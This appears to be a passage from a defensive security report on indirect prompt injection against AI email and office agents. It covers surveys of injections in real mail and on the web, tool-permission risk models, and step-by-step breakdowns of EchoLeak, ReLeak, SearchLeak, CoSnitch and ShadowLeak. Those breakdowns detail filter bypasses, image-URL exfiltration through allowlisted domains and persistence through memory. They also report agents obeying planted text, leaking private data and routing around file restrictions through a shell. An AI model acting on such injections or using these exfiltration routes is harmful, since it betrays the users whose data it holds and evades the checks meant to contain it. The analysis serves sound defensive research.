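Defenders can remove invisible characters and hidden elements before the model receives the text. They can also treat hidden text as a possible sign of an attack, because honest senders rarely use it. When Microsoft wrote a rule to flag the duplicate characters in email, it also flagged messages containing the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, because those emojis use characters from the same Unicode block. After engineers excluded the flags, most of the remaining hits came from mail-security systems, mailbox providers and researchers. Microsoft's mail filter can also take a picture of the message and extract only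 the visible text.

Removing hidden text doesn't stop an attacker who puts the injection in visible text. A manager who asks for a summary may never read the original, so an injection in normal type in the ninth paragraph could go unnoticed. The fake email thread that Ahmed reported didn't need to be hidden either.

The form in which text reaches the model also affects whether the model obeys it. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 injections from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarize the pages. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked by hand whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

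| Form of the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including technical data from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The models followed the injections most often when the input was plain text. Khodayari and colleagues attribute this to the loss of clues in the source code, which shows when a passage is invisible or only a comment. Plain text presents such a passage like any other sentence. Errors, many of them caused by long inputs, also lowered the rates for HTML and raw responses, but they can't explain the whole gap. Without the failed runs, the rate for HTML is still only about 1.4%, and the snapshots had few errors.

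This experiment is the best available evidence that parsing can remove warning signs, and the same probably happens with attachments. But it covered only web pages, and the models had no tools, so following an injection could mean just answering in German. In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and then obeyed it.

### Injections in real mail

Most of the text that attackers put into real email for AI systems is aimed at security tools, not at assistants that can send data. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reported in June that almost all the injections the mail-security company Sublime Security was finding were attempts to make an AI security tool classify a malicious email as harmless.

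Some of these emails contain no instructions. Sublime Security described a phishing message in which the attacker hid text copied from an unrelated newsletter so that a filter would classify the whole message as a newsletter. Barracuda counted more than one million phishing emails that used added text in a similar way (Underhill, 2026, *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*). A researcher told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen unique cases of hidden text in one week, but said, "We did not see it work".

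Other attackers address the security tool directly. SC Media reported on an email posing as an invoice notice, in which the attacker told AI scanners that the message was low-risk. Its attachment exploited a Windows flaw to download another file, which contained another injection. The attacker used the injections to try to get malware past the scanners and infect the computer.

Counts of hidden characters can be even more misleading. Microsoft's rule for invisible characters flagged about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. The surge lasted about three months and looked like a wave of prompt injection, but the researchers found no instructions to an AI in the sample they examined. A phishing campaign advertising business loans was using the characters to split words such as "funding" so that filters wouldn't recognize them.

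Injections aimed at assistants are rarer, though they aren't new. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (July 2025) described malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. The company's October 2026 research included an invoice email with hidden text meant to make the summarizing AI add a fake priority action to change a vendor's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. Barracuda also warned that such text could be used to tell an assistant to leak data, but in the email examples Mascellino relays, the injections were meant to get money, clicks or a better score for a job applicant.

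A campaign that Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026 comes closer to the theft from the wholesale firm. The company published its findings four days later in "Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents". *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the campaign in detail. The emails, sent mostly to financial controllers, posed as messages from the target firm's founders or chief executive. They carried fake invoices for around $88,000 in the name of a real cybersecurity company. A made-up reply chain made the conversation look as if it were already under way, and a discount that was about to expire added pressure.

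The attacker also hid an instruction for AI agents in the emails, using invisible characters inside an invisible part of the message. An agent that obeyed would forward the email and its PDF to an address at the target's own company, which appeared to belong to accounts payable. The attacker seems to have looked up the controller's username to construct this address. The invoice would then arrive from inside the firm, so someone might be more inclined to pay it.

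The attacker didn't ask for any private data, but both this injection and the theft of customer records rely on an agent that can read a stranger's email and then send mail without approval. An attacker could use the same technique to try to exfiltrate data by requesting different content and giving an outside address.

Sublime Security tested the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and others recognized the injection and advised the user to report the message. The attempted attack is confirmed, but Trent doesn't report that any agent at a targeted firm forwarded an invoice.

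### Injections on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues conducted one of the first large surveys of injections on web pages. They examined 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. The true number is probably higher, because they searched for known patterns of wording and could have missed injections that were disguised or in other languages. The archive also has little content that requires a login, and an assistant with access to private data may do much of its work with such content.

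About 87% of the injections in the survey were invisible to a human visitor. More than half were in HTTP headers, the data a server sends ahead of a page. Browsers never display these headers, and a tool that gives the model only the page's text would probably drop them too, so many of the injections would never reach an ordinary agent's context.

Only 13 of the injections, on 10 hosts, were meant to obtain data. Nine of these were aimed at the model's standing instructions and four at secrets. The largest group, with 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Thousands of others were instructions not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, or were meant to expose automated visitors by getting them to include a particular word. Another 1,521 promoted a product, a website or a job applicant.

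Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026, after its own search of Common Crawl. It first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, which mostly turned up security articles and research papers on the subject. It then had its Gemini model judge whether each passage fitted its page, and checked the results by hand. The genuine cases included a small number of attempts at data theft. The one Google describes was a site owner's experiment, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced exfiltration methods that researchers had published in 2025.

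Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be a few pages or a few thousand. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August.

None of these reports on mail and web pages documents a completed theft of private records, but they would be unlikely to find one. A survey of web pages can find the planted text but not what happened when an agent read it, and when a mail filter blocks an injection, no one learns whether it would have worked. Proof of a theft would have to come from the victim's own records, such as a log of what the agent read and sent. The evidence so far indicates that attempts at data theft are rare among the injections people have found, but it can't be used to estimate how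 many thefts have gone unnoticed.

### Comparing the routes by experiment

To compare the routes fairly, researchers would have to give the same agent the same task, tools and private data, and deliver the same injection by each route. Khodayari and colleagues varied only the form of a web page. Choi and colleagues found that their forged data misled models at different rates in web pages and in JSON tool results, but the test cases also differed.

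*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides another partial comparison. It presents *OS-Blind*, a set of 300 tasks that give harmless requests to agents operating a computer through its screen and expose them to different dangers. Each task was run three times, and an attack counted as successful if the agent did something harmful at least once. Against Claude 4.5 Opus, attacks succeeded in 80.0% of tasks with risky financial links, 57.8% of those with phishing and 44.0% of those with deceptive pop-ups. Against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, pop-ups succeeded most often, in 94.0% of tasks, while the other two each succeeded in 75.0%.

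The order therefore differed between the two models. The tasks also differed in much more than the route, and many involved ordinary online fraud instead of planted instructions. None of these experiments shows which route is the most dangerous.

Even a perfect test of obedience would answer only part of the question. For a given route r, the chance that one planted text leads to a leak is

P(leak | r) = P(arrives) × P(read | arrives) × P(obeyed | read) × P(sent | obeyed)

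where each probability can depend on the route. Most experiments put the injection directly into the agent's context, so they measure only the last two terms. A web page might persuade a model as easily as an email does and still cause fewer leaks at the wholesale firm, simply because the firm's agent reads every new email and may never visit that page.

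## Which tool permissions turn a misled agent into a data leak?

The last term in that formula, the chance that the data leaves once the agent has obeyed malicious instructions, depends mainly on the agent's tools. Tool names can be a poor guide to that chance, because an agent with no tool for sending messages may still be able to leak what it reads.

### The lethal trifecta

The best-known test for a dangerous set of tools comes from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines:

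- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data to the attacker

The warning is aimed mainly at people who connect tools themselves. When researchers report such a flaw in a finished product, the vendor usually fixes it by blocking the route that data takes out. But if a user connects one company's mail tool to another company's database tool, neither company controls the combination. A single connector can also be enough to leak data. Willison's example, a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub, could read public bug reports written by strangers, open private projects and publish changes.

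*ASTELD* (2026) applies the test to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own device, and finds that it has all three parts by design. The software that runs OpenClaw's tools has full system privileges, and no security boundary separates it from the model that reads outside text. A stranger who injects instructions into that text can therefore use those privileges.

### Does a leak need all three parts?

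The claim is close to true by definition for data theft by an outsider. The attacker needs private data to steal, untrusted content to influence the agent, and an outbound channel to get the data out. Developers may still fail to recognize these three parts, because each can be present without an obvious tool.

Private data can already be in an agent's context. In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul got Anthropic's Claude to leak a user's name, home city and employer, according to Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. The information came from the assistant's memory of past conversations, so the attack didn't need access to a mailbox or a database.

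Untrusted content can be left over from an earlier session. An attacker can get OpenClaw to change its memory files, and the malicious behaviour then survives a restart. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in long conversation threads, where text planted in one session can still be active days or weeks later. Disconnecting the inbox doesn't remove an injection that the agent has already saved.

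A misled agent can leak data through another program, even if nobody deliberately gave it permission to send data that way. Many people use agents through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack, which request the page behind any link in a message to build a preview. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* warns that if a misled agent puts private data into a link in its reply, this request can send the data to the attacker before the user clicks anything.

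Having all three parts doesn't guarantee a leak, because the model must also follow the injected instructions. Removing one part doesn't prevent every harm, either. An agent that can read untrusted mail and delete messages could destroy the firm's correspondence without sending any of it out.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) covers such cases with a two-part test. The attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Deleting mail and making a payment are sinks. For data theft, the trifecta is probably the more useful test because it includes access to private data, which developers can also remove.

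### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a database record. An agent that needs all three properties should not act autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

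Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which an attacker tries to trick into forwarding the user's inbox. The developer can remove [A] by letting the bot process mail only from trusted senders, or remove [B] by running it in a test environment with no sensitive data. To restrict [C], the developer can let the bot write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any injection from the web would still be in its context, but the agent would have no way to send the data out.

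In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, while "changing state" covers other damage. He objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy input and state changes "safe", although an agent with both can do harm without seeing private data. One of the rule's authors replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter much. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk", and the author described the rule as a minimum bar that isn't sufficient for security.

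The reply answers the objection about the diagram, but counting properties per session is still a problem. An agent could read a malicious web page on Monday and save a note about it, then open the customer database and send mail on Tuesday. If the developer treats the agent's own notes as trusted, each session has only two of the properties. The rule works here only if the developer treats any text the agent saves after reading untrusted content as untrusted too.

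Another objection is that the most useful assistants need all three properties. Meta accepts that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background tasks where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. It also warns that users may confirm requests blindly. A sales manager who approves forty actions a day may not check each one carefully.

The rule is also less strict than it appears. If Email-Bot can write only to trusted recipients, it still communicates externally, but Meta treats the restriction as enough to address [C]. Whether that prevents a leak depends on how well the developer defines "trusted".

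### What each tool supplies

The table shows which parts of the trifecta an office agent's usual tools can supply.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Yes, the whole mailbox | Yes, anyone can write to it | No |
| Send email | No | No | Yes |
| Fetch web pages | Only with access to internal or logged-in pages | Yes | Yes, in the address it requests |
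| Read a database | Yes | Yes, if outsiders can fill in any field | No |
| Write to a database | No | No, but it can store an injection for later | Yes, if the attacker can read the record |
| Run code | Yes, any files and access keys it can reach | Yes, if it opens outside files | Yes, if its programs can reach the internet |

Permission to read email is dangerous because it exposes an agent to messages from strangers and also gives it access to the user's private data. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) call email accounts the root of trust for digital identity because so many login procedures depend on them. Other services send password-reset links to the mailbox, so an attacker who gets one of those messages may be able to take over another account. An agent that can read email has two parts of the trifecta and lacks only a way to send data out.

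A database can supply all three parts if the agent can both read it and write to it. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) describes a demonstration by the security firm General Analysis. The database company Supabase had published a connector that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models. In the demonstration, a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains an injection planted by an attacker. The assistant reads a private table of access tokens and copies them into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

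Making the connector read-only, as Supabase's documentation already recommended, stops the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. But Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) still calls prompt injection the number one concern in read-only mode, because the model may reveal what it reads. If the same agent can send mail, the attacker doesn't need write access. Supabase also said it knew of no customer who had lost data through the connector.

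Limiting one channel can leave another open, and a model may treat the two differently. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted instructions to email private data but sometimes copied it to a public table.

Code execution is hard to classify because a program can do much of what the other tools do, and it can also get around their restrictions. In November 2025 PromptArmor tested Antigravity, Google's coding application, with an injection in a web page that posed as a technical guide. Antigravity's file-reading tools could not open a file containing access keys, so the agent read it with a shell command, which did not have the same restriction. The agent then sent the keys out through its browser to a website on the default list of allowed sites.

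### Web requests as a way to send data

To fetch a web page, the agent's software sends the page's address to a server. The address can include search terms or other values. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses people request. If an injection gets the agent to add a customer's phone number to an address on the attacker's site, the attacker can read the number in the server's log, even if the page is empty or doesn't exist.

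*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of leak in 480 runs. A user asked an agent to summarize a page, and the software automatically added the page's title, description and text to the context, which also contained private data. The agent sent private data to the attacker's server in about 89% of the runs. Safety checks limited to the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, since that answer could be an ordinary summary. Splitting the private data among several requests cut the leakage measured in a single request by 73% and got past simple data-loss filters.

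The agent used a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, so we can't infer from the 89% rate how often a leading commercial model would fail. But the experiment shows that a web tool can both deliver the injection and send the data.

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested a setup closer to a company assistant. Their agent could search an internal knowledge base and retrieve text from websites, but had no mail tool. The knowledge base contained a secret about an invented project. A user asked the agent to summarize a blog post that contained hidden instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up the secret and include it in a second web request. An attack succeeded if the secret reached the researchers' server.

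Rall and colleagues tested 28 models with 1,068 attack attempts each. The attempts came from 89 templates in 12 versions, one unchanged and the others reworded, translated, encoded or otherwise altered. Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of attempts, Mercury in 29.1% and Qwen3 235B in 28.3%. Fifteen models leaked it in fewer than 2%, and six of those, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, never leaked it.

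Model size didn't predict vulnerability. Attacks succeeded 28.3% of the time against the larger Qwen3 model and 8.2% against the 32B version, but in the Hermes 4 family the larger model had the lower rate, at 0.1% compared with 6.0%. Altering the attack templates generally made them less successful. The unchanged versions worked in more than 12% of attempts across all models, while Base64 encoding, once an effective disguise, did poorly. Some of the most successful templates had been public since 2023.

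These rates could be too high or too low for a real company. The researchers sent the agent straight to the malicious page, so the attacker didn't have to get the page into the search results, and they used no defences outside the model. But they tried each version only once per model, while a real attacker can try again. A low score could also mean that a model failed to complete the steps rather than that it recognized the attack. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, the study shows how few permissions an attacker needs, since the agent had only two tools and neither was meant for sending messages.

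Developers can restrict which addresses the agent may request, but data can still leak through an allowed address. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed web traffic only to listed domains, including Anthropic's own service for developers. In January 2026 Willison reported that PromptArmor had planted an access key for an attacker's account on that service. The agent used the key to upload the victim's files to that account.

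Paul's attack on Claude got around a stricter rule. The web tool could open only exact addresses that came from the user, from search results or from pages it had already fetched, so the model couldn't add private data to an address. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet, and the agent spelled out the user's name, one letter per request, by following the matching links. Anthropic fixed this by preventing the tool from following links from pages it had fetched.

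OpenAI lets its agents load an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already found it in public, since such an address is unlikely to contain one user's private data. An attacker could still assign a letter to each of several public pages and have the agent spell out private data by loading them in order. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests blocking repeat visits to the same address within a session to make this harder, but says a limited leak would remain possible.

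### Removing one permission at a time

Suppose an agent has all five of the wholesale firm's tools, and the programs it runs can reach the internet. The firm removes one permission at a time and leaves the other four in place.

| Permission removed | What the firm gains | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | The price list can't reach the agent, and the inbox is safe | Customer records, if the injection is in a web page or a complaint stored in the database |
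| Send mail | The agent can't email the records | Customer records, in a web request or through a program |
| Fetch web pages | The web tool can't bring in an injection or send data | Customer records, by email exactly as before |
| Look up records | The customer database is out of reach | Contracts, reset links and anything else in the inbox |
| Run code | The agent can't use programs to read or upload files | Customer records, by email exactly as before |

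To see why no single removal is enough, let T be the set of tools the agent holds, and let P, U and O be the sets of tools that supply private data, untrusted content and a way out. A leak through these tools requires that

T ∩ P ≠ ∅, T ∩ U ≠ ∅ and T ∩ O ≠ ∅

which means that the agent holds at least one tool from each set. Removing a tool breaks this condition only if it was the agent's last tool in one of the sets. The firm's agent has at least two in every set. The condition also leaves out channels that aren't tools, such as link previews and saved memories.

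The firm therefore has to remove a whole set. Willison considers the outbound channels generally the easiest to remove. The firm would have to take away the mail-sending and web tools, disconnect the code tool from the internet, and stop its chat window from loading outside images and previews. The agent could then still summarize mail and look up customers, but a person would have to send any text it wrote for an outsider.

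The firm could instead give the agent only the tools each request needs, which would stop the theft during the mail summary. But emailing a customer's contract to the accountant, at an address found in the mail, requires private data, untrusted content and outgoing mail together. The firm can't remove any of the three without giving up the task, so it has to limit what the agent may do with them.

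### What makes the mail tool different

An ordinary mail tool can send to any address, so an attacker needs only a mailbox to receive the data. A mailbox is free and takes minutes to set up, and the attacker doesn't have to run a server or find a public record the agent can write to. A wholesaler can't easily list every acceptable recipient in advance, since it often writes to people it has never dealt with before.

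Email can also carry more data than a web address. If the tool allows attachments, the agent can send a complete contract or a customer spreadsheet in one message. An attacker using web requests might have to collect the same material in many small pieces, and a mistake in any of them could spoil the result.

The message comes from the firm's real account and passes the usual sender checks, so an attacker can use it for more than theft, as in the fake-invoice campaign that Sublime Security observed. A misled agent could also ask a customer for more information in the manager's name.

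Stolen data is harder to spot in outgoing mail than in web requests, because the firm emails prices, contracts and customer details to outsiders every day. A web request with a long string of unusual characters may stand out in a network log, but another email with a contract attached probably won't be noticed. The mail tool usually leaves a copy in the sent folder, but an agent with permission to delete messages could remove it. Wu and colleagues list deleting messages among the tools that real email agents may have.

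### Narrower permission to send mail

The firm can restrict the mail tool in several ways without removing it.

| Restriction | What it prevents | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Sending mail without a person | Anything the manager sends without checking the draft |
| Replies only | Starting a conversation with a new address | Records sent in reply to the attacker's own email |
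| Known recipients only | Sending mail to strangers | Records sent to a supplier's mailbox that the attacker controls |
| No attachments | Sending files directly | Records copied into the message, or a link to a shared file |

Requiring the agent to save emails as drafts stops the zero-click attack, provided the agent can't send them itself. A mail provider's permissions may not separate drafting from sending. According to Nylas, a company that connects software to email services, the Gmail permission needed to write drafts also allows an application to send mail. Google advises developers to request the narrowest permissions possible, but one of the Gmail permissions it recommends for add-ons covers both managing drafts and sending. The firm deploying the agent would have to block sending in the tool itself. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same distinction for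 agents in general, noting that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorized.

A replies-only rule offers little protection against this attacker, who has already emailed the firm and only has to get the agent to answer. It is more useful against an attacker who plants an injection in a web page and may not have a message in the inbox. The rule would be stronger if the agent could reply only to a message the manager had selected.

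How well a known-recipients rule works depends on who can add addresses to the list. If the list includes everyone who has ever written to the firm, the attacker can get on it by sending an email. A list that only employees can change would stop the agent from sending the contract to a false address for the accountant. But it wouldn't help if the attacker had taken over the accountant's real mailbox. Employees would also have to add each new customer before the agent could write to them.

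Blocking attachments makes it harder to steal scanned documents and large files, but a customer record is short enough to fit in the body of a message. A link can also replace an attachment if anyone with the link can download the file.

Even a rule that lets an agent write only to its own user can fail to prevent a leak. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. In May 2026 Willison reported that these messages could contain images from outside websites, and that opening a message sent a request to the attacker's server. The image's address could include a download link for the user's files in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. The link worked without a further login, so the attacker could download the files.

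## What have attacks on real email assistants shown?

Security companies have repeatedly made commercial assistants leak their users' data, and have published the steps they used. They named five of these disclosures EchoLeak, ReLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ShadowLeak. All but ShadowLeak concern Microsoft's Copilot assistants, mainly Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams and can search a user's mail, files and chats. In all five, the data left through image requests, links in saved files, programs or web requests rather than in an email from the assistant, so removing the permission to send mail would not have stopped any of them.

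### EchoLeak and scope violation

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The team disclosed it on June 11, after Microsoft had dealt with it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

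The attack started with an email, which anyone could send. Microsoft screens text for planted instructions before Copilot's model receives it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the researchers got past this filter by addressing their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Business email is full of requests to the reader, so the filter could not easily distinguish these instructions from ordinary ones.

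Copilot then had to retrieve the email. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, so a message enters the model's context only if a search on the user's question returns it. Many such searches convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A single passage matches only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long email that the software would split into many passages and gave each one a heading on a different office topic, such as employee onboarding or leave of absence. Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various subjects.

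The researchers had considered a subtler method, making small random changes to a text. They expected that the changes would leave its meaning clear to a language model but could move its embedding a long way. With one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, where 1 is the maximum. Two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science, scored higher with the same model. The researchers didn't use this method because they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used.

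Once the email was in the context, its instructions directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information there. Ravia calls this step an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make a language model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares the model to a program that runs with high privileges on behalf of someone with low ones, which is the confused deputy problem again.

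The new term is meant to make defences more specific. Ravia cites the stack overflow as a precedent. Once programmers had distinguished this type of memory error from other buffer overflows, they could build a dedicated protection against it. A check for scope violations would look for text from outside the firm that steers the model towards data from inside it, so it wouldn't need to recognize the wording of an attack.

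However, ordinary work often requires that. If a customer emails the wholesale firm to ask where an order is, and the manager tells the assistant to answer, the customer's question should lead the assistant to the order records. The check therefore depends on how much the user meant to allow, which the software would have to work out from a short request.

The researchers needed several attempts to get the data out. They first tried to have Copilot display a link to their server with the stolen data in the address. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but missed those written in an alternative format. The user would still have to click the link, so the researchers replaced it with an image, which a browser requests automatically. The browser blocked that request because Copilot's page had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images.

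The list included many of Microsoft's own services. The researchers found a SharePoint function that would fetch an outside address, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams function did the same without an invitation. The browser could therefore request an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and a Microsoft server would forward the request, with the data in it, to the attacker.

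The attacker could obtain anything in the model's context, including the chat history, the messages and files Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the user's name and organization. The email also told its supposed reader never to mention it, for compliance reasons. Copilot then left it out of its references, so the victim would have had little reason to look for it.

Aim Labs described EchoLeak as the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application. Willison, in a note also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. The two descriptions are compatible because stealing data through a web address was an old idea, but most earlier demonstrations required the victim to click something or point the assistant at the malicious content.

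### ReLeak

After Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, the same team, now called Cato AI Labs, returned to Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attack chains on December 3, 2026. Each began with an email that could sit unread in the inbox until the user asked Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot retrieved the email.

Microsoft's filter against planted instructions failed to stop any of the three, according to Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026). Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot accepted instructions that looked like legitimate requests, though it didn't carry out direct commands. EchoLeak had got past the filter in much the same way more than a year earlier.

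The three chains differed in how the data left:

- **Image (CVE-2026-124115).** Copilot put confidential information in the address of an image in its answer. The user's browser loaded the image through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which passed the data to the attacker's server.
- **Saved file (CVE-2026-124132).** Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in its address, and saved it to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's background processing of stored files then followed the link.
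- **Code (CVE-2026-78501).** Copilot ran a program that sent the data directly to an outside server.

The saved-file chain could leak data after the conversation had ended. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in Cato's tests the requests reached the attacker's server one to eight minutes later, even if the user never opened the file. Monitoring the chat and the user's browser would therefore not have been enough to detect the leak.

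The code chain broke a guarantee in Microsoft's documentation, which stated that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, the isolated environment where Copilot runs Python programs. A wholesale firm following the advice to disconnect its code tool from the internet would have had good reason to think Microsoft had already done so. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the research, adds that customers can also use this code tool in agents they build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio. Nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

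Cato's researchers found these weaknesses with the help of other AI agents, which wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempts. Attackers can automate the same search, so a fix that blocks only one method of attack probably protects users for less time than it used to.

### Attacks that needed one click

In SearchLeak and the main CoSnitch attack, the attacker put the instructions in a web link instead of an email. *SearchLeak*, which the data-security company Varonis published on June 15, 2026, describes a link that opened Copilot's company search with a query already filled in. The search began as soon as the victim clicked, and the software passed the query to the model as the user's own request.

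The software labelled the outsider's text as the user's before the model received it, so this isn't, strictly speaking, indirect prompt injection. Training a model to treat text from emails and web pages as untrusted wouldn't help. The victim did have to click a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft domain, so filters that check a link's reputation were unlikely to block it.

The query directed Copilot to search the user's mailbox and put what it found, such as an email's title, in the address of an image. Microsoft guarded against this by converting any web code in Copilot's answer to plain text. But it did so only after the answer was complete, and the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser had already requested the image. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search fetches any image address it receives, including one on the attacker's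 server.

The email title in Varonis's demonstration was short, but it contained a security code. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, one-time codes and password-reset links often stay valid for several minutes, which gives an attacker time to use them. Copilot could also search the calendar and any company files the user had permission to open.

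CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link with an undocumented setting that ran the attacker's prompt as soon as the page loaded. The prompt kept running even if the victim closed the tab. Copilot searched the services the victim had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, and added the results to a web address. It then requested that address with its ordinary tool for summarizing web pages. In one test, the email it retrieved contained a password.

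The researchers learned about the setting by asking Copilot why a prompt couldn't run automatically. They followed up on each explanation until the setting's name appeared in a description of the protections that were supposed to have disabled it.

CoSnitch also included an indirect prompt injection. When a user asked for a summary of a malicious web page, hidden text on the page got Copilot to save the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory. The user received a normal-looking summary. The instructions then applied to every later conversation, even after a password change, until the user found and deleted them.

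### ShadowLeak and leaks from the provider's servers

ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, shows that the problem isn't limited to Microsoft. In Deep Research, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, an agent searches many sources and writes a report, and users could connect it to Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes how a single email could mislead the agent when it had access to both the mailbox and the web.

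The attacker's email contained instructions in tiny or white text. When the user asked the agent to do research using the inbox, the agent read the instructions and sent private data to the attacker. The user didn't have to open the email, and Radware reported that nothing on the screen would have revealed the theft.

Earlier attacks had mostly relied on the user's browser to load an image, Paganini (2025) notes in *ShadowLeak*. In this one, the agent sent the data from OpenAI's own servers. Defences on the user's computer or the company's network therefore could not detect the leak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

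Only EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak's image chain needed the victim's browser to make a request, and that request went to a Microsoft domain. CoSnitch and ReLeak's saved-file and code chains worked without one, which was an advantage for the attacker.

| Chain | How the instructions arrived | What the victim did | How the data left | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Image request forwarded by Teams | About five months |
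| ShadowLeak | Email | Asked for research using Gmail | Web access from OpenAI's servers | About seven weeks |
| SearchLeak | Link | Clicked it | Image request forwarded by Bing | Not stated |
| CoSnitch | Link | Clicked it | Web request by Copilot | About eight months |
| ReLeak, image | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Image request forwarded by Bing | 87 to 109 days |
| ReLeak, saved file | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Link followed by Microsoft's file processing | 83 to 105 days |
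| ReLeak, code | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Program run by Copilot | 28 to 50 days |

The times for ReLeak are ranges because Cato reported the three flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026.

### Data leaving through trusted domains

A list of allowed domains controls only the first step of a request. Let L be the domains on the list, and let F(L) be all the addresses that services on those domains will contact when someone asks them to. The places that data can reach are then

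R = L ∪ F(L)

If one service on an allowlist will fetch any address it receives, data can reach most of the internet through that service. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the browser enforced Microsoft's policy correctly, but Teams and Bing forwarded the request and the data reached the attacker. Claude Cowork had a related weakness, since an attacker could receive stolen files through an account on an allowed domain.

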